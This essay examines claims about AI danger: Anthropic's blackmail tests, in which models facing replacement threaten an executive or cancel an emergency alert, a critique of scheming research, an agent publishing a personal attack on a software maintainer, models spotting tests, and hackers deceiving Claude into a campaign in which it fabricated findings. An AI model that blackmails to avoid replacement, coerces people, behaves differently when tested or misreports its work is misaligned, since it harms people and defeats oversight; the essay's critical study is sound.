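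| Model | Developer | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

According to The Decoder, the 96 per cent for Opus 4 came from a text-only version of the test, so it does not mean that the model had become worse since May. Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the models misunderstood the prompt and made things up, then tested them on an adjusted version. In a harsher scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's aims. Anthropic called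 that set-up "extremely contrived".

The Chinese technology outlet LeiTech later cited the blackmail story as evidence that safety reports had become marketing. It argued that the reports come out with new products and that the public takes danger as proof of capability. The timing is weak evidence, because a system card reports tests made before a release, so an honest one would also appear on launch day. LeiTech also merged the two studies, saying that the blackmail rate rose from 84 to 96 per cent when the emails called the replacement more capable.

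Testing rivals' models helped Anthropic in some ways. In May, the blackmail finding concerned Anthropic's own model, but by June it covered models from across the industry. Because models from different developers behaved alike, the researchers argued that no single company's methods were to blame and that the problem ran deeper. This turned a defect in one product into an argument for the safety research that Anthropic promotes. The tests also let Anthropic examine its competitors with scenarios that, The Decoder noted, it had tailored to its own models.

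Other features of the study fit the marketing explanation badly. Anthropic's best model tied for the highest rate of blackmail, and a model from its main competitor had the lowest. A company trying to sell Claude as the safe choice would not have picked this test. Blackmail is also not a skill that customers pay for, and a business that wants software to handle its staff's email has good reason to avoid a model that might use the contents against them.

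Press reports again went further than the study. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, wrote that 96 per cent of top models chose blackmail, mistaking one model's share of runs for a share of models. Harvey (2025) was titled *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, but Anthropic had written that models "from all developers" behaved this way when they had no other means of avoiding replacement or reaching their goals. That statement can include a developer whose model does so in 12 per cent of runs, so it does not support the claim that all AI models will.

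### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised the wider field that had produced the blackmail test, the study of AI "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers treated such moments as breakthroughs without counting how often apt signs came up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and funders withdrew from the field after he published.

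Summerfield and colleagues objected first to reliance on anecdotes. Their main example was a well-known story about GPT-4 lying to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA. Readers seldom learn that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing. This objection applies less to the blackmail studies because they report how often models chose blackmail.

The second objection, about control conditions, applies more directly to the blackmail results. Researchers often give a model two conflicting instructions within a menacing story and report its wavering as alarming. Summerfield and colleagues proposed a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If the model wavered just as much, the original result would seem alarming only because of the story. Anthropic did vary its scenario,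 for instance by changing the values of the replacement system, but a more useful comparison would have restored the model's ethical options and measured how often it still made threats.

Summerfield and colleagues also complained that studies lacked a theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers who write a story in which blackmail is the only way to reach a goal are in effect hinting at blackmail, so a model that blackmails may just be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues noted that the blackmail study's researchers had admitted, in material published with it, that the story excluded other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result therefore revealed "relatively little" about the model's propensity for blackmail.

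Their last objection was to mentalistic language, which describes models as if they had beliefs and desires. Anthropic had called models "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to commit crimes offstage. The comparison helps to explain the model's behaviour, but a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real mailbox still sends a real threat.

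Summerfield and colleagues thought most of the researchers were sincerely worried, but belonged to a small, close community that expects very powerful AI soon and is prone to read too much into its results. They did not accuse anyone of marketing. If they are right, a developer's staff could overstate a danger without meaning to promote its products. Summerfield and colleagues also praised an earlier Anthropic experiment for its controls, and said they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously.

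### From possible to likely

A scenario like Anthropic's can show that a behaviour is possible. How likely the behaviour is in real use also depends on how often a model faces the same situation and what else it could do there. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies give a model 10 million email tasks a month, and that one in a million involves both a threat of replacement and a damaging secret, which makes ten such tasks a month. If the model never has an honest way out and makes a threat 84 per cent of the time, the only one of these figures that Anthropic measured, it sends about eight threats a month. If it always has an honest way out and makes a threat only 1 per cent of the time, it sends one every ten months.

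Several headlines overstated the finding by treating the blackmail rate as a forecast of real-world behavior, which the May system card did not do. In June, Anthropic described a "fundamental risk", which suggested that such behavior was more than possible but stopped short of calling it likely. Its researchers still included the warning about binary choices.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the objection that safety research should look for worst cases, however rare. They agreed that single examples can draw attention to a risk, but said that researchers must then check whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out, for example, may be cheating or may have misjudged it.

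A year later, some of the blackmail researchers took more care over this in a sequel, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written with a co-author from the UK institute. They described their new scenarios as "early warning signs" and not real incidents. They cautioned that they had deliberately searched for failures, so a low rate might only mean that they had not found the version of a scenario that would trip a particular model. They also described a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The incident shows that coercion by an AI agent can happen outside a contrived test, but not how often.

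### Zero per cent, and what it is worth

Anthropic still mentioned blackmail in its 2026 share prospectus, although by then it reported that its newer models had stopped doing it in this test. *Teaching Claude why*, which the company published that year, reports a "perfect score" for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the original behaviour came largely from the model's initial training, and that later safety training had not done enough to discourage it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover models that use tools to act.

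Training a model on examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios cut its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. These models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the June study, so they could not have learned about the scenario from it.

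The zero scores should be read with as much caution as the 84 per cent. Anthropic declined to give full results in the Haiku 4.5 system card, in a passage Willison quoted, because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests and the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Anthropic was less guarded in 2026, when it called the zeros a perfect score. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits could not yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

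## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, 2025

Anthropic wrote the scenario for its blackmail test, so outside researchers could criticise it or run a better one. In November 2025 the company made a claim about danger that concerned real events. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. Nobody could rerun the attack, and the best evidence about it was in Anthropic's own records.

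### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic noticed the group, which it called GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It named no victims but said it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

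The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks, passed them to Claude and tracked the results. They lied to Claude about the purpose of the work and approved each move to a more serious stage of the attack. Anthropic claimed that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical operations" independently, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

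Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company that wanted only to impress customers would have had little reason to mention this fault, since it would also cause problems for legitimate users.

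Anthropic was less careful in a shorter post for general readers, published under the same title. The post credited Claude with 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign", which covers more than tactical operations, and said that Claude occasionally fabricated information. It also said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the first version had exaggerated the speed at least a hundredfold. The full report had given the lower rate, which suggests a mistake in summarising it. Still, each of these differences made Claude seem more formidable to general readers, who were the least able to notice them.

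Some of the press exaggerated further. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* was otherwise one of the more thorough articles on the case. But it opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", when Anthropic had claimed about 30 attempts.

### Evidence that other defenders could use

Security companies often publish reports on hackers, which readers expect to contain certain information, most importantly indicators of compromise. These are traces that an attacker leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers it used, the internet domains it registered and the digital fingerprints of its files. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that an organisation that finds the same traces in its own systems can infer that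 the same attackers have been there.

A list of the addresses of computers that the attackers controlled would help other organisations protect themselves and check the investigator's claim. If a chemical company searched its records and found that one of its machines had contacted a listed address in September, its staff would know to look for an intruder and could tell others that the campaign was real.

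Readers also expect a description of the attackers' tactics, usually matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Attackers change their habits more slowly than their computer addresses, which they can replace in minutes. Extracts from logs show what happened and when. Victims who come forward can confirm or dispute the account.

According to The Stack, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn found that Anthropic's report did not say which tools the hackers used, what they took, who was at risk or how an emergency response team would recognise an AI agent on its network. A consultant known as Kostas T summed the report up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained no actionable intelligence. In a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025),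 he took the lack of indicators as a strong sign that Anthropic did not want to be "called out". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. If so, those organisations could search their networks for the indicators, but a chemical manufacturer without an agreement could not, and neither it nor any outside researcher could check the claim.

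Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out victims' names, because a named victim may lose customers or face lawsuits, and organisations that expect exposure may stop cooperating with investigators. It is a weaker reason to leave out indicators, most of which identify the attacker's equipment. Some indicators point to victims, though, since hackers often launch attacks from computers they have already taken over. Publishing any indicator also lets the attackers learn what investigators know. Other investigators have managed these problems. Murray cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had recently joined foreign governments in publishing detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. The same month, OpenAI matched hackers' misuse of its models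 to the MITRE catalogue.

But indicators would have shown only that the campaign happened. A victim's records contain the commands that reached its computers but do not show whether a person or a model chose them. Volexity had to infer the use of language models from the pace and variety of the campaigns it studied and from some nonsensical decisions. It cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. To check how much Claude had done, an outsider would have needed Anthropic's logs of the hackers' sessions. Anthropic could have let an independent firm examine those logs in confidence and publish its conclusions without exposing any victim.

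### Familiar tools and few successes

Beaumont also complained that the hackers had used "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic itself wrote that the operation had relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use legitimately. It concluded that attacks of this kind could spread quickly because the hackers had needed so little that was new. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers instead compared AI to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades, which are useful but did not greatly increase what hackers could do.

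Beaumont's two complaints are slightly in tension. If existing defences already catch the tools, leaving out the tools' fingerprints did little harm to defenders, though it still stopped anyone from checking the claim.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 90 per cent figure itself. He asked Ars Technica why attackers should get what they want from a model so often when everyone else has to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Anthropic's own account partly explains this, because the model evidently hallucinated for the hackers too. A model can do 90 per cent of the work and do much of it badly. Hackers can also tolerate failure better than most customers. A company needs its payroll program to work every month, whereas hackers who attack thirty targets need to break into only a few.

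Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people working by hand would have done better. The answer depends on how much labour each attempt takes. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. Suppose, with invented success rates, that a team of ten attacks 30 organisations by hand and gets into ten, while one operator with Claude attacks 30 in the same time and gets into five. Ten such operators could attack 300 and get into 50, five times as many as the team working by hand. Automated attacks can therefore be a serious danger even if few succeed. But Anthropic published no comparison with human hackers, so its report did not establish how much Claude helped.

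### Why would Chinese spies use an American model?

According to The Stack, the security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group that wanted secrecy would probably build its own system, because a large American company was likely to notice misuse of its models. She concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington.

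Klein told CyberScoop that he blamed the Chinese state partly because the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. He said they also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he could not reveal. The working hours would fit a private contractor in China as well as a government office, so the attribution depends mainly on the overlaps, which Anthropic did not publish. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

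A simpler answer to Saade and the Grugq is that the hackers may have chosen Claude for its quality. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected its answers to train their models. If companies with good models of their own went to such trouble to use Claude, hackers may also have preferred it. But this accusation also comes from Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

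### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it had not made clear which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the results were. Readers could not answer these questions from the percentage, because Anthropic never defined what it had counted.

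Anthropic based the figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and "activity patterns". Several requests a second is good evidence that nobody was typing each one. But an ordinary scanning program also works faster than any typist, so speed is much weaker evidence of how many choices the model made.

Anthropic also measured Claude's share of the work in different ways. It wrote in one place that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of "tactical operations" and in another that it did that share of "all tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". The examples in the report seem to use a further measure, time. In one, Claude works for one to four hours while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. If one hour of Claude's work goes with two minutes of review, and four hours with ten minutes, Claude did about 96 or 97 per cent of that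 work by time, which is above the range Anthropic claimed. Either Anthropic was not counting time, or it included human work that the example leaves out.

This invented campaign shows how much the choice of measure matters. Hackers spend 400 working hours building a framework and then use it against ten organisations. Each attack has 20 steps, and Claude carries out 17 of them. For each target, Claude runs for six hours and issues 3,980 commands, while people work for half an hour and issue 20. People also make five critical decisions per target, such as whether to break in and what to steal, in line with the four to six per campaign that Anthropic reported.

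| What is counted, over ten targets | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 39,800 | 200 | 99.5% |
| Hours during the attacks | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Steps | 170 | 30 | 85% |
| Hours including building the framework | 60 | 405 | 13% |
| Critical decisions | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Claude's share of the work falls inside Anthropic's range only when measured by the number of steps, and that number depends on how finely the work is divided. Splitting one of Claude's steps into five would raise its share without changing what happened.

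Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework had been the hardest part and that people had done it, so the 13 per cent is a fair measure of Claude's share of the work in this small campaign, but it would be a poor forecast for a larger one. If the hackers used the same framework against 100 organisations, Claude would work 600 hours and people 450, and Claude's share would rise to 57 per cent. Anthropic's worry makes most sense for repeated attacks, because people would do most of their work only once.

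Easterly's question about ordinary tools requires a different calculation. Suppose scanners and scripts from before the AI boom could have handled 100 of Claude's 170 steps in the example. Claude then added automation to only 70 of the 200 steps, or 35 per cent. This figure comes closest to measuring uplift, and it would be the most useful to a defender judging how much the threat has changed.

Anthropic could also see only what the hackers did with Claude, a limit it acknowledged. It reported signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions succeeded, and it could not see any work those teams did by hand. If they spent 100 hours inside the victims' networks in the example, Claude's share of the hours spent attacking would fall from 92 per cent to 36.

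Anthropic could have said more plainly that people built the system, picked the targets and approved a few decisions in each attack, and that Claude did most of the routine work in between. Klein came close to saying this when he told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back. A reader who saw only the headline figure would have expected far less supervision.

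### The charge of marketing

Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted by BleepingComputer, accepted that AI was "a super boost" but called the report "marketing guff". Parts of it do read like marketing. Anthropic said it should keep building models that hackers could misuse in this way because the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. It also advised security teams to try AI for detecting threats and responding to incidents, which are services it sells. Dangerous capability findings rarely lead so directly to a sales recommendation. The report also brought a quick political benefit in the form of a call for tougher regulation, which led LeCun to renew his charge of regulatory capture.

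Anthropic also wrote that its investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse data from the attacks. A few pages earlier in the report, it explained that Claude had exaggerated its findings when the hackers gave it similar work. Anthropic's staff may well have checked every result, but the company did not describe how in the report.

Anthropic had overstated Claude's hacking skill before. The Stack reported that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code with "trivial prompting". Security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a non-expert audience. The misstated attack speed in 2025 also made Claude look more capable and also appeared in a text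 for general readers, which suggests that Anthropic loses accuracy when it simplifies.

The incident also hurt Anthropic in some ways. The company had to disclose that hackers had fooled its safeguards long enough to attack about 30 organisations, and that its product had helped them steal data from some. Customers might reasonably worry, and victims might sue. Anthropic softened the embarrassment by adding that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across other developers' models, although it had seen only how its own were used.

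Most experts who took the report seriously defended a more modest version of it. Saade thought tools like Claude clearly gave attackers speed and scale, but was unsure whether this made up for the tools' limits. Murray noted that many tasks in an intrusion resemble ordinary programming, which Claude Code does well, so it was unsurprising that hackers used it. CyberScoop reported some independent evidence that such an operation was feasible: researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier that year and used a ChatGPT model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Few critics denied that hackers were using AI, so the dispute was mainly about whether the campaign was the "fundamental shift" that Anthropic had announced.

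### Later evidence

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared GTG-1002 with 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It reported that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and had used 30 techniques from 13 of the 14 categories in the MITRE catalogue. The information about techniques supplied part of what djnn had found missing seven months earlier. Half of the banned accounts had used 16 techniques or fewer, but several that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more than 30.

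GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic designed the score, which takes account of the model's contribution to the harm, and applied it to its own records, so the result reflects the company's opinion of the case and does not test it. The study is more useful for showing how unusual the campaign was. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, and most had used it to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Guru and colleagues also reported that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, but conceded that better detection might explain part of the rise. Verizon, the telecommunications company, published some of these results in its annual report on data breaches, but this is not independent confirmation because the data came from Anthropic.

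Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September and covered seven kinds of misuse. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several hacking groups, including the addresses of computers they had used. WDBO noted that the report also included snippets of malicious code and prompts. Outsiders could therefore check some of the claims. One case overlapped with work by Microsoft, which in July had described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests. Anthropic had moved towards the practice its critics had asked for, but the report still did not include indicators for GTG-1002.

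Complaints continued anyway. The National (2026) quoted an X user who said that Anthropic was making more claims "that cannot be verified". The objection was weaker than in 2025, at least for the groups whose traces Anthropic had published, but it still applied to claims about Claude's share of the work. Anthropic wrote that AI agents had done "nearly all of the work" in one intrusion, with no more explanation than it had given for the 80 to 90 per cent.

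In the same report, Anthropic discussed autonomy in general more carefully. It described a range, from hackers who asked Claude for programming help to systems that ran for days with little supervision, and added that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. It also wrote that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. A high percentage of automated work can therefore mean that attacks are cheaper and more frequent, but not more harmful. The 2025 report had not made this clear.

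Anthropic now called the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", though it had earlier expressed high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. This may only be loose wording in a passing reference. Citing its own investigations, Anthropic also said that attackers of every kind had since adopted the same way of working, and that anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of it. That week, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI backed a different accusation in the report, that Chinese AI companies were systematically copying American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Neither the agencies' advisory nor Microsoft's work dealt with GTG-1002. Government researchers tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but tests of a later model cannot show how much Claude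 did for these hackers in September 2025.

Anthropic also discussed the incident in its October 2026 share prospectus, among more than 90 pages of risks to its business. According to NDTV Profit, the company again attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said the group had tried to infiltrate roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a limited number of cases. NDTV Profit's summary does not mention the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic had told security teams in 2025 that the attack was a reason to use AI for defence, and in the prospectus it told investors that such misuse could cost them money.

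## Claude Mythos Preview, held back from the public in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to sell to the public. Anthropic said the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The hackers of 2025 had mostly used Claude to run familiar tools, but Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's account, could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks.

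A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a program that its developers don't yet know about. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner would not allow, such as giving an intruder control of the machine.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that developers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that the model had combined to take over a computer.

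*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. The paper attributes this skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, not to training for hacking. Programmers, who are among Anthropic's main customers, could therefore also learn from the warning that a much better coding model existed.

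Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted safeguards that would block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to test them first on a less risky Opus model. It set up Project Glasswing to give Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it for cyber defence. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

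Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described a model that its maker "says is too dangerous to release to the general public", almost the same phrase that had been used about GPT-2. Anthropic's own announcement was more limited, since the company said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone. Its technical post ended by mentioning job openings, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 had.

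### How much the 181 exploits show

The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues explained that the exploits targeted a program imitating part of Firefox. The program lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had also fixed all the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The figure of 181 was the number of successful attempts to exploit a set of known flaws, but someone who read only the number might have pictured 181 ways into an up-to-date browser.

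Anthropic did not publish the exact number of attempts. If there were 300, Mythos Preview succeeded 60 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 1 per cent. If there were 600, Mythos Preview's rate would be 30 per cent.

The best reply to this objection is that both models faced the same simplified target, so the gap between them is real even if neither number predicts how often an attack on a real user would work. Anthropic also reported harder tests. In one, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that got past a browser's sandbox. In another, which covered about 7,000 places where open-source programs accept outside data, it took full control of ten up-to-date programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. But Anthropic ran all of these tests itself and chose which to describe.

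### The British government's network test

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself, without relying on Anthropic's figures. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

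In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, with results that it published in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete runs of the 32-step attack | Complete runs of a second range, "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; averaged 16 steps | None |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10; averaged 22 steps | None |
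| GPT-5.5, May figures | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise ranking. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, and 9 of their 20 combined runs succeeded, one would complete at least three more runs than the other about 37 per cent of the time by chance. Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower make chance a less likely explanation, but they also come from ten runs.

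The institute acknowledged the limits of its test. Its researchers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also thought that both models would probably do better with a larger computing budget, so the test may have understated their skill in that respect, even if the lack of defenses made the attack too easy.

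These results are the strongest support for Anthropic's claim because the institute is a public body that does not sell AI models and designed the test itself. They confirm a large improvement over Opus 4.6 at carrying out long attacks, but the test did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of zero-days.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence and separated finding flaws from writing exploits for them, two skills that the announcement had not distinguished. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

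Epoch AI also explained that some evaluators, including the institute in its first test, had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version. Sceptics who called the two models equal were often right about the version they had in mind.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. Such a rise could come from a better model or from more people searching. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing and a new one finds one for every $800. A company that goes from spending $10,000 on the old model to $100,000 on the new one will find 125 flaws instead of 10, but the old model would have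 found 100 on the larger budget. Because Anthropic handed out up to $100 million in credits, much of the rise may reflect spending.

Critics also pointed to cheaper models. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In May the security writer Bruce Schneier cited an analysis that found a smaller, cheaper model "just as good", though he noted that it needed more help from its user. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also stated that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

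How much help a small model needs matters, because recognising a flaw in a few suspicious lines is easier than finding those lines in a large program. But the objection weakens Anthropic's most quoted claim, the thousands of zero-days, and Carlini and colleagues partly conceded it. They wrote that Opus 4.6 and other companies' models were already "extremely competent" at finding flaws, and urged defenders without access to Mythos Preview to use them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers said that the model's ability to build complete attacks had worried them most and was a main reason for limiting its release. The outside evidence is also strongest for that ability. A more accurate announcement would have put the exploits before the count of flaws.

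The companies that used the model were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla evaluated Firefox with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). According to Epoch AI, Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though it had not found any new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said models of this kind had done a year's worth of simulated attacks in under three weeks, and Amazon Web Services said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expected from human testers.

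Partners received the model free, and several sell security products, so they had some reason to judge it generously. Mozilla's account is more persuasive because users and rival researchers can inspect Firefox's code and its fixes.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Outsiders have audited curl more heavily than almost any other program, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, but this test comes closest to the comparison critics had asked for, because other tools had scanned the same code first.

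### False alarms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic in The Observer in April for giving no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws) and no comparison with existing automated tools. According to the AI Now Institute, she said that withholding the model also served the company's "safety first" image, because Anthropic could present the lack of any release, even a limited one for independent evaluation, as a public service. She later told the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks in this narrative", and The Guardian quoted her calling the announcement "a marketing post".

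The false-positive rate matters because people have to check every report. If each check takes two hours and 9 in 100 reports are false, finding 91 real flaws takes 200 hours. If 80 in 100 are false, finding them takes 910 hours, and a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings may give up long before then.

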